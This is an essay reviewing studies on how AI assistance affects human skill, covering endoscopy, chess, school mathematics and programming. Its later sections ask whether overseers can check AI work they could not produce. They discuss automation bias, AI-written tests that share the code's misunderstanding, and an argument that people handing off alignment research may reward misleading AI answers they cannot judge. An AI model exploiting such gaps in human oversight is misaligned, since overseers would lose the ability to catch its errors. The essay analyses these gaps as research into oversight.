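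Several trials found that AI barely improved detection during colonoscopy. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, reported detection rates of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without it at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* also found no significant difference among experienced doctors (34.5% with AI and 32.9% without). In Taiwan, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant gain only in patients who had tested positive for blood in the stool, and most of that gain came from very small adenomas. At Stanford, doctors did slightly worse with the software (40.1%) than without it (41.8%), and the unit stopped using it.

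Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the successful trials may have overstated the AI's benefit. If doctors in a trial alternate between working with and without AI, and the AI makes them careless on the days without it, the comparison group's results will be worse than those of ordinary care. Zhou replies that nobody can tell whether this happened without checking if the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

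A study of the US Veterans Health Administration largely avoids this problem. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 randomly chosen hospitals and clinics that received the software with 97 that had not yet received it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, where doctors had no AI to get used to. So at least some of the benefit is real. However, doctors with the software did not find more growths of other kinds.

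Finding more adenomas is useful only if it prevents cancer, and many of the extra ones are so small that they might never have caused harm. The American Gastroenterological Association's guideline, *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, Shung and colleagues, 2025), estimates that using AI in colonoscopies for 10,000 people would prevent 11 bowel cancers and two deaths, and would lead to 635 additional follow-up colonoscopies. It makes no recommendation for or against AI because the evidence is too uncertain. A panel convened with the BMJ made a weak recommendation against routine use in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), relying on a simulation that showed little or no effect on cancer over ten years. The European Society of Gastrointestinal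 Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour.

### Is it fair to practise on patients?

As long as expert panels disagree about whether patients should have the AI at all, a doctor can hardly wrong a patient by leaving it off. The Polish trial's organisers relied on this reasoning. They did not need patients' consent, partly because colonoscopy with and without AI were both routine care. If the American estimates are right, a clinic that left the software off for one patient in ten would allow about one additional cancer for every 10,000 people it examined, and would spare some of the others an unnecessary follow-up colonoscopy.

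The patients who bear that small risk may not be the ones who benefit, but patients benefit from a doctor's skill even when the software is working. Detection software can only mark what the camera shows, so it misses anything behind a fold in the bowel that the doctor fails to check. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, point out that current products do not warn doctors when this happens. Every patient therefore depends on the doctor's technique. Medicine already accepts a similar trade-off when trainees learn on real patients under supervision, because otherwise there would be no experienced doctors later.

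Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy* that doctors have a duty to maintain their core detection skills and to explain to patients how and why they are using AI. By the same logic, a doctor who leaves the AI off to practise should tell the patient. Some patients will refuse, and they should be able to. Leaving it off only for low-risk patients would reduce the harm, but these patients have few adenomas, so doctors would get little practice in finding them.

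Withholding AI from a patient just to give a doctor practice would be hard to defend when using it clearly gives better results. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez describes, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan in the standard way. Radiologists can still practise by writing down their own judgement before looking at the AI's marks, so that the woman gets the benefit of both.

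This is harder in a colonoscopy because it happens live, but a second person could watch the AI's screen and speak up before the camera moves on. The editorial on the Japanese study mentions a trial in which a second observer monitored the software in this way. The arrangement takes staff time, and it may be poor practice if the doctor searches less carefully because somebody else is watching the AI, as the mammogram readers did when they expected the AI's help.

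## How help on demand keeps skill from forming: chess and classrooms

Researchers who trained endoscopists with AI rarely tested them afterwards without it, so their trials could not reveal never-skilling. That test is easy in chess because players compete without a computer, so every tournament game measures unaided performance. The Elo system converts the results into ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them over many games, with a draw counting as half a point. Mistakes in chess practice also harm nobody, while missing an adenoma can harm a patient.

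Chess programs, called engines, have outplayed the best people since Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) puts the engine Stockfish's rating at 3,641, while the world's best players are rated around 2,800. Engines are rated mainly on games against other engines, so the comparison is rough, but taken at face value it means a top grandmaster would score less than 1% against Stockfish. A learner who asks an engine for a move will nearly always get a better one than a human coach could suggest.

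Chess engines also suit long experiments. Hamsa Bastani, who helped run the experiment described next, told Knowledge at Wharton that nobody can properly study the long-term effects of ChatGPT while the models keep changing.

### Twelve weeks with a button

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani had chess club members train at home for 12 weeks, alongside their usual coaching. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 players had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

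Everyone played against an engine set to their own level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the app alerted the player that an optimal move existed, without revealing it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed that they had found the best move or revealed it and explained why it mattered. The researchers randomly gave some players a button that revealed the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes this button as the only difference between the groups.

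Players with the button did better in their training games at first, but worse when the researchers tested them without AI. Over the 12 weeks, their unaided performance improved by 30%, compared with 64% for players who had only the automatic tips. The gap remained when the researchers retested the players weeks after the training ended, so it is unlikely that players with the button did worse only because they had just lost it.

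INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, by Poulidis, traces the loss to requests for help with positions that were hard but within the player's reach. Asking about trivial positions, or about positions far beyond the player, made little difference. This is plausible, since people learn little from finding a move they already knew or from studying a position they cannot solve. But the researchers randomised only who had the button, and the players chose when to press it, so the finding about difficulty is less secure than the difference between the groups.

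Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. On that rough assumption, lost practice explains a little under half of the gap, and the rest comes from learning less in each game. Many players told the researchers that pressing the button reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding, which may be why they played less.

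Players pressed the button anyway, and their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 by the twelfth, when they were asking for a move every three or four turns. They knew this was hurting their learning. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on", one said. Stronger players over-relied on the button as much as weaker ones did. It hurt learning less among players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even the most motivated learned less with the button than without it.

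This casts doubt on plans to hold back by willpower alone. The players had joined a club to get better at chess and understood the trade-off, yet they asked for help more often over the weeks. When the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of those with the button picked "no tips", the most popular answer. That choice would also have removed the automatic tips, although players who had only those tips learned twice as much as players with the button.

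*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who is tempted by quick rewards and needs effort to resist them. An AI that helps unskilled researchers succeed but stops them learning by doing can make this researcher worse off even if they never use it. Economists usually assume that an extra option can't do this, because people can ignore it. The AI can also lead the researcher to choose a short project with an immediate reward over a long one with a larger reward. The effect depends on what the AI makes tempting, and in other versions of the model AI leads the researcher to acquire more skill.

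The experiment does not support avoiding AI altogether. Players in the more successful group had AI help throughout, at moments the software chose, and saw the best move whenever they missed it. Glessmer adds that both groups improved more than club members who did not use the app. Those members were not randomly assigned and may have been less keen, so this is weak evidence that the app helped. Still, the button seems to have slowed the players' learning without stopping it, a milder problem than never-skilling.

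### What people learn from engines

AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have and teach them to grandmasters. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns behind whole sequences of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI could learn to use it from examples. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each pattern.

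Four grandmasters, three of them with ratings above 2,700, first attempted the puzzles alone. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred line of play for each puzzle and finally tried new puzzles built on the same ideas. All four matched AlphaZero's choice more often on the new puzzles than on the first set, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

One idea involved improving the position of one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero placed a bishop where it would provoke a pawn into advancing, and the advanced pawn later made it possible to sacrifice the queen. A grandmaster chose a more natural square for the bishop but appreciated the point after seeing the full line. That player solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before seeing AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards. The lesson did not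 convey another idea, playing for space with fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right move in a different puzzle after it.

Each player tried only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest improvement, from 38% to 44%, amounts to one more correct answer. The study had no comparison group, and the final puzzles may have been easier. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's preferred move, so the results show that the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero, but not necessarily at winning games. Even so, an improvement from zero to five correct out of 12 is hard to explain by luck alone. The players were also among the strongest in the world, and few human coaches could have taught them anything.

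Ordinary players seem to get much less from engines. Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 people over more than five years on Lichess, a free chess site where an engine can review a finished game, rating each move and showing what the best one would have been. Players who used the reviews appeared to improve, but they were also more motivated and more skilled to begin with. After accounting for this, Riedl and Bogert found no average effect on learning. Stronger players used the reviews more often and benefited more from them, so access widened the gap in skill.

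Players who review a finished game have already made every move unaided, so the reviews should have helped if making an attempt before getting help were enough. One possible reason they didn't is that players rarely used them. On average, players reviewed 1.2 of their first 50 games, and most reviewed none. They may also have reviewed the wrong games. In an earlier version of the study, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert found that players asked for feedback far more often after successes than after failures. Feedback on failures improved their later performance, but feedback on successes made it worse. It is plausible that people learn more from finding out why they lost than from going over a win, but the revised paper found no average effect, which is a reason to treat these separate effects with some caution.

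Riedl and Bogert also used 42 updates to the site as natural experiments and found that AI feedback made players' strategies more alike. Overseers who all learned from the same AI might likewise come to share its blind spots. The chess results do not establish whether that would happen, but the possibility is a reason for some overseers to learn from other sources.

### A champion who trained without engines

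Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest world chess champion in December 2024, at 18, and was defending the title against Javokhir Sindarov in Geneva in late November 2026 (IANS, *World Chess Championship*, 2026). He had become a grandmaster at 12 without using engines to prepare, which was very unusual by then. After a game, he looked for his mistakes himself. At 11, he would ask his coach, Vishnu Prasanna, not to reveal the solution to a problem until he had worked on it (Rediff, 2024).

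Avoiding engines was Prasanna's idea. In an interview, *Deep Thoughts on Chess Improvement by Gukesh’s coach GM Vishnu Prasanna*, he calls it "just an experiment" and says no other pupil ever agreed to it. He thinks Gukesh came to understand his own thinking better, including which positions he liked and disliked, and became good at saving bad positions. Prasanna had a personal reason to be wary of engines. In Open's article *D Gukesh*, he says relying on them too much was one of the things that had damaged his own play.

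In February 2019 Gukesh visited Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion. Anand told him that he could continue without engines for now but would have to start using them at some point, according to ChessBase India's *What happened when Gukesh and Pragg visited Vishy Anand's home in Chennai*. Rivals who prepare their openings with an engine can set traps that a player thinking alone at the board may not escape. Prasanna's general advice is less strict than the regime he gave Gukesh. He suggests that players do without engines until they reach a rating of about 2,200, and Gukesh was already rated about 2,300 when they began working together in 2017. Prasanna says engines do harm when a player doesn't know why a move is a mistake.

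Gukesh's career shows that a child can become a grandmaster without engines when nearly everyone else uses them, but it doesn't show that he would have been weaker with them. He worked about ten hours a day, skipped his school exams and lived 15 minutes from a grandmaster. He was also the only pupil willing to accept the experiment, so he probably differed from the others in ways that would have helped him anyway. *Gukesh Dommaraju*, an article from the international chess federation (FIDE), counts him among the "computer generation" who learned with engines, which is hard to reconcile with the accounts of his early training. Many of his contemporaries did learn that way, and some play about as well as he does.

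The order in which he learned is more useful to other people than the fact that he avoided the engine. He built his own judgement first and started using the engine once he could question its suggestions.

### The school mathematics trial

A chess engine's move is almost always good, but in 2023 a student who asked a chatbot for help with mathematics could easily get a wrong answer. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how chatbot help affects learning in a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The trial ran over four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

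In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions. Teachers supplied it with the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and it gave hints without revealing the answer.

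| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the AI groups combine the average for students without AI with the estimated effect of each tool. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five marks out of 100. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores. The lack of harm is reassuring, but the result is disappointing for a teaching tool, because students who used it learned no more than classmates with a textbook.

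Unlike the chess players, who understood what they were losing, students who used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less. Students who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. A student who judges their progress by how well practice went would see no reason to hold back from using the AI.

GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it might have done harm by teaching students wrong methods. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests this by comparing problems on which the chatbot made more or fewer errors. The chatbot's errors of logic, by far the more common kind, badly lowered students' practice scores but did not significantly worsen their results on the matching exam questions. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the harm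 was students using the chatbot as a crutch.

The estimates imply that on a practice problem GPT Base always got wrong through faulty logic, students using it scored about nine points lower than students who had only their books. Many students must have copied answers they couldn't check. Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, so students would rarely copy a mistake, but they would have even less reason to try the problems themselves.

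The trial has two important limits. Students took each exam right after practising, so their scores are weak evidence of what they remembered a month later. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways, since it had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. The analysis of errors suggests that withholding the answers explains most of the difference in results, but a tutor that gave students the correct answers would have tested this more directly.

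A similar problem seems to occur outside experiments. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million learning interactions recorded over ten years on ALEKS, an online mathematics programme. They conclude that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and how much they learn from them. This evidence is harder to interpret than a randomised trial, because much else about schooling changed over those years, but it agrees with the Turkish result.

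### Giving up sooner

Help on demand may also make people less willing to try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 open beside them. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so these participants could get one by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave participants three more problems. Everyone could skip any problem.

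| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had help. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment found a significant difference in both.

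According to a comment linked from Glessmer's page, participants received the same pay however long they spent on the study, so they had good reason to finish quickly and little reason to start thinking hard when the AI was suddenly removed. That is a fair objection to calling the result a loss of ability, since adults do not forget fractions in ten minutes. The participants without AI had also just practised on a dozen similar problems, so some of the gap may come from practice the AI users missed. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated would have helped to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of practice.

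But flat pay does not explain the whole result, since both groups received it. Having the AI for a few minutes seems to have made effort less appealing once it was gone. This resembles the carelessness that Budzyń and colleagues suspected in their endoscopists, and it could also affect an overseer who switches off the AI to practise. Nobody has shown how long the effect lasts. If it wears off within the hour, an overseer could avoid most of it by practising at the start of the day, before using the AI.

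### When to ask, and what to ask for

In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mostly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications and 77% for the group without AI. These two groups of AI users had done about equally well on the earlier test. But they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have cared more. The school trial is better evidence for hints because the researchers decided who got them.

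*HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides students to ask for targeted help while they solve problems. Knowledge retention improved by 1.9 points for students using the tool, compared with 0.3 for those using an ordinary chat. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would have pasted in the whole code and then pasted back the response. How people asked for help also mattered in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers.

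Full answers can still help people learn if they come after an attempt. Chess players without the button saw the best move every time they missed it, and the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's complete lines, but only after committing to a move of their own. They could then compare their thinking with the answer and see exactly where it went wrong. People who see the answer first have nothing to compare it with, and it is easy for them to mistake following an explanation for being able to produce one.

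Making students wait for help does not have the same effect as having them attempt the work first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text before a test. Some had an AI tutor for the whole period, some had to read alone for ten minutes first, and some had only the text. Fischer and colleagues predicted that reading first would work best, but students with the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, which was not statistically significant. The difference between immediate and delayed access could be due to chance (p = 0.066), but the result does not support making people wait.

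This fits the other experiments better than it seems. The students were trying to understand a text, and the tutor could explain it but could not take the test for them. Those with immediate access asked questions as they read, while those who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared. Ten minutes of reading also did not require anyone to commit to an answer. Help seems to do the most damage when it completes the step a person is trying to learn, and much less when it clears up something blocking that step. Still, the gains were largest among students who said they were less prone to procrastination and distraction, so self-control mattered here too.

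Hamsa Bastani suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many they can request. Such limits may be necessary for people who cannot stop themselves from asking. For those who can, the evidence favours something less demanding than refusing all help. The engineer with the broken service could look for the fault for half an hour and write down a diagnosis before asking the AI. If the problem turns out to be trivial or hopeless, they lose little by asking sooner. If it is hard but they are making progress, it is worth continuing alone, although this is also when the chess players found the button hardest to resist.

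## Whether checking an AI's work requires being able to do it

The chess players and students had to solve test problems alone, but an overseer mostly judges solutions that an AI has already produced. If people can judge work they could never have done themselves, overseers can consult the AI as often as they like and still be able to check it. The only remaining reason to hold back would be to keep human understanding for its own sake.

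People can often check work they could not do themselves. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of Sudoku, where finding the solution means trying many candidates but checking a finished grid is trivial. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, yet as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out, checking a proposed answer takes a split second. The checker only has to multiply the proposed primes, and doesn't need to know how anyone found them.

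### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Much of what people ask of AI is easy to check in this way, according to *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026). Anyone can click a link to see whether it is real. A programmer can run a piece of code, and have an AI write many small tests for a larger system. A mathematician can check a proof with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that confirms each step follows from the previous ones. An Anthropic employee described Claude as amazing for everything "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

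People can use these checks without being able to solve the problem themselves. The checks also stay equally strict over time, whereas a human reviewer may get tired or come to trust the AI after a long run of good answers. If every AI output came with a check like this, overseers would have little reason to hold back from using a more capable AI.

Somebody still has to decide whether the AI proved or tested the right thing. Suppose a mathematician asks whether every object of a certain kind has some property, and the AI gets the formal definition wrong, so that no object fits it. The theorem is then true only because it applies to nothing, and Lean will accept the proof. Tests can mislead too. A sorting program that throws away all but one of the items will pass a test that its output is in ascending order. A programmer who has seen sorting go wrong would also test that nothing is missing.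 Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers who oversaw coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the same AI wrote the code and the tests, it may have misunderstood the task in both.

Formal verification goes further than testing by proving that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. According to the blog post *9th December 2025* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring it into mainstream programming, because AI-written code needs stronger checks and AI makes the difficult tools easier to use. People would still have to write the specification, which can take as much work as writing the program but requires a different kind of knowledge. A payroll manager who cannot program knows that nobody should be paid twice in a month, and may know it better than the programmer does.

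Checking can even be harder than producing. The writer of a secure program can stick to simple methods they understand, but a checker has to deal with whatever the program contains. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that this is mainly a problem when there is an adversary, because the checker must then be ready for any input. Another reply is that the checker can reject anything unclear and ask for a new version. That is a good rule when an AI can rewrite a program in minutes, but it is less safe if the checker judges clarity poorly, since repeated requests may just produce a version whose faults they can't see.

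### The client who cannot tell

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth argues that people who hand off work they do not understand usually fail, and often do not find out. The essay is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

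A client who doesn't know the field may ask for the wrong thing or misunderstand the answer. They may also hire someone as ignorant as they are, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fraud. With AI, the equivalent of hiring is choosing which behaviour to reward in training. People who can't tell good alignment research from bad will reward whatever looks good to them.

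Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has proposed. The model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds no attempt to deceive, so their boss decides to trust the answer. They all overlook that the answer is not an assessment of the plan. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one. Trial and error cannot correct them, because people won't try to fix a problem they don't know exists.

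A reviewer replies under the essay that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. Otherwise, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and good ideas would have no advantage over bad ones in open debate. The reviewer thinks people could get some value from an AI's research if they moved one step at a time, thought at length about each proposal and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

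Understanding a result still takes knowledge, even if it is easier than inventing it, as the reviewer says. Other mathematicians are the first to be convinced by a correct proof of a hard theorem, and everyone else mostly takes their word for it. Wentworth doesn't ask overseers to be able to do the research either. He thinks a client with partial understanding is usually better than one with less, and that the boss in his example would have been more likely to notice the error after thinking about ways alignment can fail besides deception. So an overseer probably needs to know the subject well enough to follow the work and ask hard questions. That supports holding back only if people can't learn this much without doing some of the work themselves.

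### Does doing the work make a better checker?

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested this on 18 people. The task was to keep a cursor on a moving target, and occasionally the cursor began to respond differently to the controls. Some participants steered by hand and others watched an autopilot steer. All had to pull a trigger when they noticed a change. Those who steered detected the changes faster and more accurately.

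After three days, some of the people who had been steering switched to watching, and they detected changes better than people who were watching for the first time. *The Internal Model*, an earlier report of the experiment by Kessel and Wickens, adds that a third group watched in both halves and gained no significant advantage from the same amount of practice at watching. These results are the most direct support for the premise, but they come from groups of about six people, and following a dot on a screen is very different from reading a contract.

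In a review titled *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron (2019) calls other research on detecting failures "sparse and contradictory". In one experiment, people detected 70% of engine faults when they managed the engine by hand and under 40% when a machine did. But in a 1977 study, 15 professional pilots landing a simulator in zero visibility missed failures only in the part of the flying they did by hand. One proposed explanation is that doing the task helps if it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to notice them. The zero-visibility landings probably left very little attention. Both studies compare people doing a task with people watching it, so they do not show whether someone who did the task last year checks it better today.

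A more recent experiment measured skills much closer to those an overseer of AI needs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and debugging, but not writing code, because Shen and Tamkin thought people could easily look up syntax errors.

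Programmers who had used the AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who had not (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The programmers with AI did not finish significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program.

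The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that both groups had read plenty of code, but the group without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The median participant encountered three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio runs its tasks, which the quiz then covered. If Shen and Tamkin are right, people learn to find errors largely by making them, and an AI that writes correct code removes that opportunity. But the breakdown by question type was exploratory, and the sample was small.

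Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
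| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who handed the checking to the AI scored lowest. The two who scored highest let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. This is weak evidence that an overseer can learn from work they did not do, because it comes from only two people. They also chose their own approach, so they may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

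The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn. The quiz also didn't involve reviewing an AI's code by the usual methods, such as running it. The experiment therefore shows that using AI can slow the growth of a skill used in checking, but not how many more errors these programmers would have missed in a real review. Shen and Tamkin think that coding agents would have a larger effect because they need less human participation than a chat window.

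In Anthropic's staff study, the source of the paradox of supervision, people who check AI-written code at work reported using Claude in 59% of their work, yet more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something from a very talented junior engineer, and thought only people with experience would have spotted the problem. A senior engineer said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by programming "the hard way". Some engineers occasionally solve problems without Claude to keep that judgement.

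Others at the company were not worried. One admitted their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if needed, which fits the evidence that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Another compared the change to earlier moves towards higher-level programming languages, after which most engineers no longer understood how a computer manages memory but could still build software. But the tools that took over memory management follow fixed rules, while an AI has to interpret what its user wants and may get it wrong.

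The staff study can't settle the disagreement, because it didn't test anyone's skills. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to volunteer. The interviews took place in August 2025, when Claude could do much less on its own than it can now. The interviews do show that people whose work depends on catching Claude's mistakes believe they catch them using knowledge they gained by programming.

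### Having the means to check is not enough

An overseer can fail even when checking takes no skill. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They steered with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

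The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who relied on it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Those with the aid still did better overall than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7, because it helped them with the other events.

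Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one all failed to reduce either kind of error. Explaining automation bias to students reduced the errors they made when the aid gave wrong instructions, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed just as many events that the aid had failed to announce. These results count against relying on a second reviewer or an on-screen reminder.

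Professional pilots make these errors too, at a rate of around 55% in simulator scenarios where the information they needed was available, according to the World Economic Forum article. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues experimentally made some pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. They found that pilots who said they felt accountable regardless of the experiment were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though these pilots may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so an overseer's sincere report of having checked is weak evidence that they did.

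Reading a gauge is so easy that people would hardly improve by practicing without the aid, so holding back cannot be the main remedy for automation bias. Skill probably helps indirectly, though, by making checks quicker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. An experienced engineer who can check a function in a minute is more likely to check it than a novice who would need an hour.

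Moderate skill may not protect people much, however. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists to 24.8%, barely above that of inexperienced ones. Only very experienced radiologists did clearly better. The experimenters had first shown everyone ten correct suggestions to build trust.

### What a missed error costs

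Suppose 20 of an AI's outputs contain errors. Overseers who catch 80% of these miss four. If their skills fade and they catch only 60%, they miss eight, so a one-quarter drop in the catch rate doubles the number they miss.

How many errors overseers catch depends on both their skill and how often they look. Suppose an AI's work contains 20 errors. Someone who would recognise 80% of them but properly examines only half the outputs catches 40% and misses 12. A less skilled colleague who would recognise 60% but examines everything misses eight. An organisation could therefore spend heavily on practice and still catch fewer errors than one whose staff read everything they approve.

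Improvements in the AI can also make up for a loss of skill in its overseers. If a new model makes ten errors instead of 20, overseers who catch 60% let four through, the same number as the more skilled overseers did with the old model. The organisation has lost nothing overall if the errors are of the same kind, but they may not be. Better models and automatic tests remove the easy errors first, and those that remain probably take the most skill to find. If tests catch 15 of the original 20, the same overseers may catch only one of the last five, which again leaves four. They would then be catching only one error for every 1,000 outputs, and whether that justifies their practice depends on how much damage the error would have done.

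### Which checks need practised skill

Oversight covers many jobs, and only some of them require being able to do the work being checked. The ordering below is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody seems to have measured it across tasks.

| What the overseer has to judge | How they can check | Practised skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a link works or two factors give the right product | Click or multiply | Almost none |
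| Whether a proof is valid or code passes its tests | Run the software | Very little |
| Whether the theorem or the tests capture what people wanted | Read the statement and look for missing cases | Good knowledge of the subject, but not the ability to produce the solution |
| Whether code has a hidden fault or a scan shows a tumour | Examine it closely | A lot, and much of it probably comes from doing the work |
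| Whether a research plan or system design is sound | Argue it through, often with no clear result for years | The most, and experts may still disagree |
| Whether to take over from a failing system, and how | Do the job | The full skill |

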